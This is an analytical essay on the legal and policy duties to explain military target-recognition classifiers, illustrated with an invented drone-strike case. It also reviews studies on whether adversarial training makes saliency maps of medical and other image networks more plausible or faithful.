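Few of the duties that apply to X-ray software also apply to a military classifier, partly because the EU AI Act exempts purely military systems. If an army lent its software to the border police, the Act would cover that use. The other rules come from the law of war, most of which is older than modern neural networks, and from the policies that defence ministries and alliances have written for themselves.

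Suppose an army flies a drone over farmland and runs automatic target recognition on the images. The developers trained the classifier adversarially and added a detector for altered inputs. One morning the software labels a vehicle "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.93. A captain looks at the image for twelve seconds and approves a strike, but the vehicle is a lorry carrying irrigation pipes, and the strike kills two farm workers. Nobody had tampered with the image, so the defence made no difference. In the same hour, the detector rejects the image of another vehicle, parked under patterned netting. The screen shows "no class" and nobody looks again. The vehicle is a launcher, and that afternoon it fires on a supply column and kills four soldiers.

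In this invented case, the army had to satisfy its own lawyers and testers before using the software. The captain needed good grounds for the strike when she approved it, and investigators will want records afterwards. No binding rule at any of these stages requires anyone to explain why the network produced a particular label.

### Legal review before anyone uses the software

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, binds more than 170 states. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A classifier probably counts as part of a means of warfare if soldiers use its labels to choose targets.

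The article sets no procedure for the review, and states need not publish the result. Mohan (2022) notes in *Managing Expectations*, a brief on explainable AI in the military, that several states resist standardised legal reviews of autonomous weapons and prefer voluntary or internal ones. Developers therefore have to convince government lawyers, and usually nobody outside government learns what convinced them.

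The lawyers must ask whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target, and in which surroundings. For a classifier, the answer depends largely on error rates, which are easy to misread. Suppose the software recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers. In a test on 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, it labels 450 launchers correctly and 5 other vehicles wrongly, so 99% of its "launcher" labels are right. Over farmland with 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, it produces 9 correct "launcher" labels and about 10 wrong ones. A lawyer who saw only the first result could approve the software for a place where about half of its "launcher" labels are false. A test with a realistic mix of vehicles would have revealed this problem, whereas an attribution map for each label would not.

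A defended classifier also needs tests against an opponent, whose paint, netting and plywood fall outside any threat model based on small pixel changes.

The United States never ratified the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy. Its main policy on autonomy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It sets guidelines to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The Federation of American Scientists, summarising the 2012 version, included enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure. The directive's definition of failure also names spoofing and decoys, so it readily covers adversarial examples. The directive requires tests in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take practicable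 countermeasures, which is a better test of a defence than accuracy on ordinary images.

Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with some exceptions. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 rewrite added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on development.

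This senior review is for weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If an operator selects each target, the directive treats the system as semi-autonomous and does not require the senior review. The captain approved the strike on the lorry, so under American rules her system would need testing and a legal review but not the three officials' review, even though she took twelve seconds to approve the strike. The GDPR's limit to "solely" automated decisions has a similar weakness.

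*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Under the proposed wording, the captain's approval would still keep the classifier outside the definition. But the analysis also says the new definition would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include the classifier. The question is practical because, according to CSIS, automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine.

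The public sees very little of this process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to share information about specific weapons under review. Secrecy has a purpose, since an enemy could use a published list of the classifier's weaknesses to decide what to paint on its vehicles, but it also means that outsiders have to take the quality of the review on trust.

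### What "traceable" and "explainable" cover

In 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, and the 2023 directive applies them to weapons. Under the "traceable" principle, relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", and methods, data sources and documentation should be auditable. A team that can say where the training images came from, who labelled them and how the tests went has met most of this requirement, even if nobody can explain why the classifier gave the lorry a score of 0.93.

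Elsewhere, the directive says that hardware and software should have appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Personnel must therefore be able to explain the technology and the data, but it would be a stretch to read this as a duty to explain each output to a captain.

NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use for AI include "explainability and traceability". Under this principle, AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", through review methods and national or NATO-level validation. The principles are a political commitment, so a member state that ignored them would not be breaking a treaty.

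The British wording comes closest to covering individual decisions. In a 2022 policy paper, the Ministry of Defence adopted "understanding" as a principle, under which relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems "and their outputs", and designers must build in the means to do so. In November 2024, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) turned the ministry's principles into mandatory direction for its own teams. The text seems to allow two readings. A British captain could fairly argue that a label is an output, so the screen should help her understand it. Her superiors could reply that she understands "rocket launcher, 0.93" appropriately if she knows how often such labels are right over farmland.

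A newer American instruction shows that people use "traceability" to mean different things. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules that took effect on 8 September 2026. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. An investigator could use such a record to find out which AI tool had written part of the targeting program, but not to reconstruct what the classifier did with the image of the lorry.

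### Twelve seconds at the screen

Once the software is in use, the law of war applies to the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack. Distinction requires them to attack only combatants, civilians taking direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. These duties bind parties to Protocol I by treaty, and their core binds other states as customary law. American policy also requires commanders and operators to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, as Garamone (2023) reported for the Defense Department's news service in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System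 Directive*.

The captain therefore needs a justification for believing that the vehicle is a launcher. Legally, it can come from a network, a radar or a scout with binoculars, and no set percentage defines how sure she must be. Since a revision in July 2023, the US Law of War Manual has instructed attackers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A label that is wrong half the time in this area would be weak evidence on its own. A second source, such as a radio emission typical of launchers, would strengthen her justification much more than a higher score from the same network.

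An explanation could still matter under the duty of precaution. Suppose the software could display an attribution map, and it showed that the label depended almost entirely on a row of parallel tubes. The captain might have asked what else has parallel tubes. If the map was one click away and she had time, a lawyer could argue that opening it was a feasible step towards verifying the target. On that argument, the law would require her to use an available explanation, but it wouldn't have required the army to buy software that offers one. The argument is weaker if such maps often mislead, because opening one would then do little to verify the target.

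The classifier is even less useful for assessing proportionality, because its label, robust or not, contains no information about the workers standing behind the lorry.

### What investigators can find out

Under the military doctrine of "command responsibility", a superior is criminally responsible for crimes by subordinates if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A neural network cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't make a commander criminally responsible for its errors. The captain is responsible for her own decision to strike. A war crime generally requires intent, knowledge or something close to them, so an honest mistake about a lorry is usually not a crime, although it may still breach orders or lead to discipline.

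The outcome of one criminal investigation, which involved no AI, depended on what a commander believed and what he had done to check it. In September 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an airstrike on two fuel tankers that insurgents had hijacked near Kunduz, and it killed civilians as well as insurgents. German prosecutors closed the criminal case in 2010 because he had believed that only insurgents were there. He had relied partly on an informant and had checked with him several times. As with a defended classifier, nobody could inspect the informant's reasoning. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) the European Court of Human Rights found no fault with the investigation.

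Investigators in the lorry case would want the original image, any cleaned version, the label and score, the detector's value, the software version and a copy of what the captain saw. The documentation requirements in the texts above cover some of this, but none is as specific as the AI Act's rule that hospitals keep logs for at least six months. If the army stored only the label, investigators could probably establish that the captain trusted the software, but they might never find out whether the error came from the pipes, the lighting or an update the week before.

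Explanations could matter more for a second mistaken strike on a lorry than for the first. Suppose engineers examine the first strike and report that the network treats parallel tubes as a launcher. If a colonel reads the report and keeps approving strikes based on the same labels near farms that use irrigation pipes, the colonel can no longer call the next mistake unforeseeable. The report would be useful evidence against the colonel, even though it was written for engineers and commanders.

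The families of the farm workers have no right to that report under any of these texts. The American position on who answers to them is clear. A Defense Department official said in a statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official also said that under Directive 3000.09 a human has always been in the loop. That is hard to reconcile with the directive, which sets out how to approve weapons that engage targets without further human intervention. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

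### What had changed by late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent the past three years drafting elements of a possible agreement, and its wording on explanation kept changing. An earlier draft listed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which Article 36 (2025), a campaign group named after the treaty provision, counted among the core elements of human control. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, omitted that list but kept more practical measures, such as understandable interfaces, training in the system's limits, steps against automation bias and internal mechanisms for investigating incidents.

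Participants in an online consultation in January pointed out the missing words, according to Acheson's (2026) *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. By July, a new draft had restored the list. Its paragraph 39(c), as described by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the "operation and functioning" of these weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation welcomed the change, saying it gave the text greater legal consistency.

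The UN's disarmament office lists a further draft dated 3 September (UNODA, 2026), and the group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of that session. Another United Nations transcript records Türkiye's position that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standards beyond existing law. In November, the convention's review conference ended without binding rules. *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted such rules quickly, while arms-producing states including the United States, Israel and Russia objected. The conference needed unanimity and settled for two more years of work on proposals that may end up optional.

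So the July clause is not binding. Even if it were a treaty, it would not have helped much in the case of the lorry, because the December draft defines these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening, and the captain intervened. "Explainability of operation and functioning" could also mean either a general account of how the weapon works or a reason for each engagement, which are very different things to build.

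The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) focuses on the effects of autonomous weapons. In 2021 it recommended prohibiting those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In August 2026 it urged states to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027 that would ban systems that target people directly and restrict targets to "military objectives by nature". These are objects such as tanks and launchers, which are military however they are being used, unlike a farmhouse that soldiers have occupied. The restriction would shorten the list of things a classifier may look for, but the classifier could still mistake a lorry for something on the list.

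The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which CSIS dates to 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and made the review annual. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions, which suits a defended classifier well. The memorandum does not mention explainability or traceability. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and the deadline fell on 3 September. No revised directive seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available version. If the new directive follows the memorandum's vocabulary, the words "explainable by relevant personnel" could disappear, although the memorandum does not order their removal.

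| Text | Legal force | How close it comes to explaining one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol I, Article 36 | Binds the parties | Reviews the weapon in general |
| Protocol I, duties in attack | Bind the parties; the core also binds other states as custom | The attacker needs grounds for choosing the target, from any source |
| Directive 3000.09, with "traceable" | US policy, mandatory inside the department | Staff can explain the technology and data |
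| NATO principles | Political commitment | Applications are "appropriately understandable" |
| JSP 936 | UK policy, mandatory inside the ministry | Relevant people appropriately understand outputs |
| UN draft of July 2026 | None | "Operation and functioning" are explainable |
| Red Cross position | Recommendation | Users can explain the weapon's effects |

### Whether command responsibility needs explanations

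The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that waging war justly requires somebody whom we can fairly hold responsible for civilian deaths, and that there may be no such person when the weapon is truly autonomous. Applied to an opaque classifier, the argument is roughly that we can fairly blame a commander only for what she could foresee and control, and that she cannot foresee what she doesn't understand. By this reasoning, nobody is fairly to blame, because nobody understands the network.

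Campaigners make a related, more practical demand. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots calls users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of meaningful human control, without which it sees no meaningful accountability. In another submission, it argued that understanding a weapon's effects depends on explainability, predictability, reliability and traceability. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to concerns about accountability, among others.

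Mohan also illustrates what can go wrong inside a black box with a study of 133 AI systems, in which 44.2% showed gender bias and 25.7% showed both gender and racial bias. A weapon programmed not to attack humans could in principle attack a woman because its vision software failed to recognise her as human. The weapon would be following its rules, and no one would discover the fault until the attack. This is a strong argument for examining the software carefully beforehand, but a weaker one for explanations, since testing recognition separately for women and men of different races would expose the same fault.

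Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that a system's behaviour can be foreseeable even when it cannot be explained. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI or only simple AI, and soldiers use them responsibly because they know when the weapons work and when they don't. Wood thinks the same can hold for opaque systems, which he compares to a combat assault dog. Nobody can read the dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with it can predict its behaviour well and recognise situations in which it may misbehave. A psychologist who understands dogs in general would predict this dog's behaviour less well. It also seems reasonable to hold the handler responsible for mistakes. Wood recommends that armies assign dedicated handlers to AI systems, ideally from training onwards.

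Wood values explanations for engineers, who can use them to design a system and to find out what went wrong. He expects little from them during a mission. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody is there to read them. If someone is overseeing it, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a long one takes too long to read in combat. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which the heatmap of evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the heatmap of evidence that it shows a transverse flute. A soldier who has seen many sensible-looking maps beside correct labels may begin to treat the map as a justification for the label. Wood also worries that explanations will persuade armies that any generally trained operator can supervise any system.

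In the lorry example, both sides would welcome engineers finding the reliance on parallel tubes before the software went into service. Their disagreement is about the captain's screen, where Wood's argument is stronger unless someone shows that such displays help people catch errors. Mohan, who is more sympathetic to explainable AI, also reports that interpreting explanations can hinder users' performance.

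Wood's account is weaker when the enemy studies the classifier. A handler knows the system from its past behavior, and an attacker looks for inputs that will make it behave differently. Engineers will also retrain the detector as attacks change, so the handler's experience will only partly apply to the new version. The December UN draft addresses this by calling for a fresh review of modifications that significantly affect target identification. Handlers would also have to train regularly with a red team (colleagues playing the enemy) that tries to fool the system, and do so again after each update.

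### The launcher under the netting

The rejected image is a harder case for both sides. Wood assumes that armies acting in good faith will set their systems conservatively, accepting more missed targets to avoid false ones. This is a sound rule for strikes, because "no class" gives nobody grounds for an attack and the law of war contains no general duty to attack a possible launcher. But the law does require a defender to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control, so missing a launcher within range of a town would also raise legal questions. If the victims are the army's own soldiers, the miss is mainly a military failure.

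But a conservative detector also gives the enemy an easy way to hide if operators treat rejected images as empty. The launcher's crew would only have to make the launcher look strange enough for the detector to reject the image, whereas getting a wrong label would require making it look like a particular harmless object.

Those who want explanations would be partly right to say that the captain needed to know why the software refused. As with the X-ray, a more specific message, such as "possible camouflage pattern", would have prompted a second look. But highlighting the netting would not have shown her what was underneath.

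Testing could have given her something nearly as useful. Suppose trials had shown that among 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them launchers, the detector rejects 50, and 4 of these are launchers. A rejected vehicle then has an 8% chance of being a launcher, against 1% for vehicles overall and about 0.6% for those the detector accepts. She could not lawfully strike a rejected vehicle on that basis, since 92% of them are harmless, but she would have good reason to look at rejected vehicles first. The army could set up this rule without explaining any single rejection, and if a commander had seen the figures and set up no procedure for rejections, it would be fair to hold her responsible for that. Similarly, Directive 3000.09 requires a system to break off an engagement or obtain further input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement as its commander and operator intended.

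A ship under missile attack doesn't have time to look again. Wood notes that close-in weapons for missile defence mainly use speed and heading to decide whether something is a threat. If an image classifier on such a ship abstained, the ship could fall back on those measurements, which paint would not change. The safeguard in this case is the limits on use, because the designers decided in advance what the weapon may do without a label.

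The enemy can also lower the 8% figure. If it drapes the same netting over 200 decoys, the detector may reject 250 vehicles, of which 4 are launchers, so the chance that any one of them is a launcher drops to 1.6%. The earlier trials would no longer describe the area, and the captain could not send a drone to every rejected vehicle. An explanation could now show engineers that a single pattern is causing most of the rejections and that the enemy has probably learned how to trigger the detector. The engineers could then tell the captain to stop relying on the rejection rate, but she would still need a sensor that the netting doesn't fool to find the 4 launchers.

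## Radiologists rate the explanations of adversarially trained networks

The rules for hospitals and armies rarely require an explanation of a single label, but a developer can still offer one, usually a saliency map if the network is adversarially trained. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) had six radiologists rate such maps. The radiologists rated the maps from adversarially trained networks much higher than those from ordinary ones, which suggests that the defence makes a medical network easier to explain as well as harder to fool. However, they could judge only whether the maps were plausible, and the evidence on whether such maps are faithful to the network is more mixed.

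### Six radiologists and 300 images

The group, based mainly in Aachen, used 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 MRI slices of knees with intact or torn ligaments, and 6,691 small CT images of lung tumours. For each type of scan, they trained one network normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with dual batch normalisation, which uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images. The training attack changed each pixel by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

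Each map shows the gradient of the loss for every pixel, or how fast the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The radiologists independently rated the maps of 100 randomly chosen images of each type. A score of 0 meant that the highlighted spots had no connection to the disease, and 5 meant that the map pointed to the disease clearly and unambiguously.

| Scan | Standard network | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained, dual batch normalisation |
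|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The differences between the networks were statistically significant for every type of scan (p < 0.001), and the standard networks' maps looked almost like noise. But even the best scores were modest. The X-ray maps in the last column averaged between 2, a "doubtful" moderate connection on the radiologists' scale, and 3, a definite but partial one. Ratings of those maps also varied a lot (standard deviation 1.56), so a radiologist would probably find some helpful and others useless.

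Adversarial training might improve a network's maps simply by showing it more varied images. To test this, Han and colleagues trained more networks on X-rays with random noise added. One radiologist rated the maps for 100 X-rays, giving average scores of 1.14 for weak noise, 1.35 for strong noise and 2.14 for adversarial training. Worst-case changes therefore seem to improve the maps more than random ones do, although this rests on one person's ratings of one type of scan.

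The knee scans show how an explanation can be faithful to a network without being plausible to a radiologist. The maps of the adversarially trained network without dual normalisation often highlighted fluid in the joint, which can accompany a torn ligament but is not specific to it. Their average rating of 0.74 fairly measures how well they guide a radiologist to the tear. But if the network did rely on the fluid, radiologists gave those maps low ratings for accurately showing what it used.

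The loss in the study compares the network's output with a known label, but in a clinic nobody knows the correct label for a new patient yet. The software would have to use the network's own answer instead, which could change the map most when the network is wrong.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the small MRI and CT collections and had less effect on the large X-ray collection. With dual batch normalisation, Han and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy overall. Accuracy did fall significantly for pneumonia, which they attributed to the condition's rarity (2.4% of the images). On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the dual network was also slightly worse than the standard one at recognising some conditions, such as an enlarged heart. They leave open whether the maps improve clinical reliability or accuracy.

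### Why a per-pixel limit makes maps sparse

The maps of adversarially trained networks look cleaner mainly because they are sparse, meaning that most pixels have a gradient near zero. The reason lies in the inner step of the min-max formula, where the attacker looks for the change that increases the loss most. For a small change δ, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient g. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε does best to move each one by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

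max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε · ( |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ| )

Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like ordinary training with a penalty of ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Similarly, an attacker could lower the toy mole classifier's score by 3ε because the absolute values of its coefficients, 2 and −1, add up to 3.

A small example shows why this penalty favours using few pixels. Suppose pixel A differs by 2 units between healthy and diseased images, pixel B differs by 1 unit, and a linear classifier has to separate the two groups by a score of 2. A classifier that uses only A needs a weight of 1, so its absolute weights add up to 1. A classifier that uses both, with weights of 0.8 and 0.4, achieves the same separation (2 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 2), but its absolute weights add up to 1.2, so the penalty is higher. If the attacker's limit applied to the Euclidean length of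 the whole change, the penalty would depend on the Euclidean length of the weights. That length is 1 for the classifier that uses only A and about 0.89 for the one that uses both, so training would favour using both pixels.

This argument is only an approximation for small changes, and it doesn't show where training ends up. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a more complete result for networks with a single hidden layer. They studied a close relative of adversarial training that penalises how far the output can move in the harmful direction within ε of each training example. It also includes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. As the examples and neurons become more numerous and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier f with the lowest achievable loss.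 If several classifiers share that loss, training selects one that minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α · [f]

where ‖∇f(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradients for image x, [f] measures the complexity of the classifier, and α is the strength of the weight decay relative to ε.

Experiments with deeper networks on everyday photographs fit the theory. Training with a larger ε gave sparser gradients, and even an ε small enough to hardly affect accuracy increased sparsity. Weight decay and training against Euclidean attacks did not increase sparsity, as the two-pixel example predicts. The proof supports the explanation for the radiologists' maps but does not establish it, because it does not cover deep networks or the original form of adversarial training.

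The penalty does not ensure that the surviving pixels are medically relevant. The metal letter that marks the left side of an X-ray might even be more likely to survive than a tumour, because it is so bright that an attacker limited to small changes can hardly weaken it.

The theory also predicts a gradient of zero for many images and a sparse one for images near the boundary between classes. The network could therefore label an image confidently but produce an almost empty map. Han and colleagues rescaled their gradients to run from −1 to 1, and rescaling each image separately in this way can make a very weak map look as strong as any other.

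### Which path produced the maps

Batch normalisation keeps a network's internal activations in a convenient range. It subtracts a mean from each activation, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. After training, the network uses stored averages.

With dual batch normalisation, clean images pass through one set of these layers, N₁, and attacked images through another, N₂. The two paths share all their other weights, θ, and training minimises the average of

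L( f(x; θ, N₁), y ) + max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ, N₂), y )

When the network is in use, the software has to choose a path without knowing whether an image is clean. The clean path probably preserves accuracy and the attacked path probably preserves robustness. Han and colleagues observed that swapping the normalisation layers changed the loss surface dramatically, even with the same shared weights, and that adversarial training had not over-smoothed it on the clean path. They also found that many consecutive layers carried nearly the same information on the attacked path, as in the network trained adversarially without dual normalisation, whereas the clean path resembled the standard network.

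Zhang (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, independently studied the method and questioned the usual explanation for why it works. Many researchers believe that clean and attacked images differ so much that they need separate means and standard deviations. Zhang found that the gap between the two kinds of image is not very large and that separating the learned scales and shifts matters more. These scales and shifts also characterise the network's robustness at test time. If that holds for medical networks, choosing the clean path gives up at least some of the defence.

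The main text of the Aachen article does not specify which path produced the rated maps. If the maps came from the clean path, the penalty on gradients affected them only through the shared weights. If they came from the attacked path and the labels came from the clean one, the maps explained a different computation from the one that produced the labels. A manufacturer could let a detector choose the path for each image, but then an attacker would only need to fool the detector. A regulator told that such a network is accurate, robust and easy to interpret should ask whether all three claims hold for the same path.

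### Fractures and the surgeons' marks

The radiologists in Aachen gave an overall impression of each map. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) instead compared maps with experts' marks on X-rays of broken bones. They used five defended networks from RobustBench, a public ranking, and one standard network. All six had been trained on everyday photographs, and the researchers retrained only the last layer of each to separate fractured from healthy bones. They then attacked the networks with ten steps of projected gradient descent and an ε of 4/255, about three times the limit used in Aachen.

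The researchers measured agreement with the experts on 69 X-rays of fractures by calculating what share of the marked points fell among the most salient pixels. A random map would cover about 5% of the points with its top 5% of pixels and 15% with its top 15%.

| Network | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack | Marked points in top 5% of pixels | Marked points in top 15% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
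| MeanSparse | 99.21% | 86.96% | 31.65% | 62.72% |
| Swin | 97.63% | 82.21% | 26.02% | 59.08% |
| NIG | 97.63% | 79.45% | 20.85% | 47.99% |
| Revisiting | 99.01% | 78.85% | 33.28% | 60.88% |
| Light | 98.62% | 69.37% | 17.47% | 40.47% |
| Standard | 93.48% | 0% | 10.39% | 25.84% |

Every defended network's explanations covered more of the fracture than the standard network's. The standard network did even worse with integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its top 5% of pixels covered only 3.64% of the points, less than the 5% expected by chance.

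Six networks are too few to support Najafi and colleagues' claim that their findings "prove" that robust models give explanations closer to clinically meaningful areas. Coverage did not follow robustness exactly, since Revisiting ranked fourth under attack but had the best coverage in the top 5%. The networks also differ in architecture and earlier training, either of which could have improved the maps. It is also unclear who the experts were, because the authors refer in different places to an orthopaedic surgeon, a radiologist and two orthopaedic surgeons.

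The high coverage may also arise simply because adversarially trained networks tend to respond to shapes and contours, and a fracture is a break in a contour. A basic edge filter, which cannot recognise fractures, might cover many of the same points. Including one in the comparison would have shown how much of the coverage depended on recognising fractures.

An explanation can also be about the attack instead of the label. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) studied a network that predicts how well people can see faint objects in CT scans of a plastic test block. Adversarial training cut the success rate of one strong attack on the network's visibility scores from about 50% to 7%. The researchers then compared original and attacked images and found that certain measures of texture changed consistently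 when attacks succeeded. This could help an engineer find a weakness, but it would not explain a particular score.

### Whether steadier maps are more faithful

A stable map is not necessarily faithful, and some researchers think the two properties conflict. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that an explanation's stability depends on the network's robustness, so a robust network gets stable explanations "for free". For a network that is not robust, they recommend adding a smoothing function, but argue that the steadier explanation may then be less faithful. They present this trade-off as general. The gradient maps from Aachen involved no such added smoothing, so the result is not direct evidence against them.

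By contrast, a theorem in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) suggests that making the map steadier could also make it more faithful. If small changes to an image change the map much more than the network's output, the map must describe the network badly for at least some of those changed images.

The answer may depend partly on how faithfulness is measured. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) introduces a method for stabilising maps. The method slightly lowered the faithfulness of some maps on traditional measures but raised faithfulness significantly on measures designed to be robust.

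In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tested adversarial training on three collections of small, non-medical images. The saliency maps became sparser and changed less when the researchers added random noise to the image. But they did worse on a measure, where lower is better, that compares how much the map changes with how much the network's outputs change while the predicted class stays the same. For plain gradient maps, it rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on pictures of clothing and from 2.33 to 2.55 on small photographs. A user could therefore see the explanation change noticeably while the predicted label and its score hardly change.

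Part of this increase may come from a steadier network, because the measure can get worse when the map changes more or when the outputs change less, and adversarial training is meant to make the outputs change less. Bhusal and colleagues reduced the problem by slightly blurring the activations in an early layer. They also tested faithfulness by removing the highlighted pixels and measuring the effect on the network. Adversarial training left faithfulness roughly unchanged for plain gradients. For integrated gradients, it raised the score from 0.42 to 0.49 on small photographs and from 0.33 to 0.40 on larger ones. In these experiments, the maps became sparser without an apparent loss of faithfulness.

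A deliberate attack on an explanation is a harder test than random noise. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), an attack on a table of census data left 87.6% of the eight top-ranked features in place for an ordinary model, but 68.4% for a model labelled "AT", presumably for adversarial training. The gap was small or absent on two other tables, so the result may not generalize.

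Sanity checks test whether a map depends on the network at all. A researcher changes the network's weights and draws the map again. If the map looks the same, it cannot show what the network learned. According to *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023), passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The Aachen results are encouraging because the same method gave very different maps for networks with different weights. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which plain gradients also passed the sanity checks.

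A plausible map can still mislead people about the network. Bhusal and colleagues showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision and asked whether, based on the explanation, they trusted the classification. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust rose from 2.02 for ordinary networks to 3.08 for adversarially trained ones. But the adversarially trained networks made about twice as many mistakes on clean images, roughly 20% instead of 10%. They were much more accurate under attack, so more trust would be reasonable where attacks are common, but the students could not tell from the maps alone whether that was the case.

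### Building the explanation into the defence

Ordinary adversarial training improves maps only as a side effect. Chen and colleagues point out that a map can be very stable and still highlight a misleading region. To try to fix this during training, they add terms to the classification loss. One penalises the network if an attack changes its output or its heatmap, and another penalises it if the heatmap differs from a reference map of the regions the network should use.

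Ideally, an expert would provide the reference picture, but experts are expensive. Chen and colleagues instead use a greyscale copy of the image, reasoning that contrast often marks an object's outline. This may be reasonable for a photograph of an animal, but an X-ray is already grey, so the reference would be the X-ray itself. The heatmap would then favour the brightest areas, such as ribs and metal markers, and give less weight to a faint nodule.

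Under attack, the method correctly classified 98.23% of one set of photographs, compared with 77.43% for the next best method. On a harder set, it classified 55.66% correctly, while no other method reached 8%. The main comparison did not include plain adversarial training, so it is hard to tell how much the heatmap terms contributed. According to the paper, however, removing any one of the terms reduced either robustness or explanation quality.

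The explanations got mixed scores. On pictures from one wildlife camera, hiding the highlighted area lowered the probability of the correct class by 86.47 points, compared with 54.50 for ordinary training. Giving the network only that area lowered the probability by 51.28 points, compared with 26.32. The area was therefore important to the decision but not enough for it. The paper claims to offer "human-interpretable justifications", but the heatmaps give no reason to think that the label is right.

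Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use explanations to decide what the network should ignore. Their method repeatedly hides parts of the image to estimate how much each part affects the output. It then suppresses parts that look irrelevant, overly sensitive or unstable, and repeats the training. It judges relevance using a second network, a ResNet-50. They report better robustness on small photographs. In a hospital, however, if the ResNet-50 missed an early tumour, the method could treat the tumour as irrelevant and train the defended network to miss it too.

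*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested networks that could rely on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the correct label in the training data but is not the intended evidence. Training that guided the explanations improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness. One variant reduced the networks' dependence on the shortcut but made their explanations less faithful, so each property needs its own test.

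### What a plausible map justifies

Suppose the chest X-ray software reports a nodule and its map highlights a faint spot in the left lung. The map gives the radiologist a good reason to look at the spot again. If she sees a nodule there, her own reading and the software's track record can justify a CT scan, and it hardly matters whether the network relied on the spot. If she sees nothing, the map adds little to the label. When the label is "no nodule", the map has nothing to highlight, so it could not have reassured the patient whose tumour the hospital missed.

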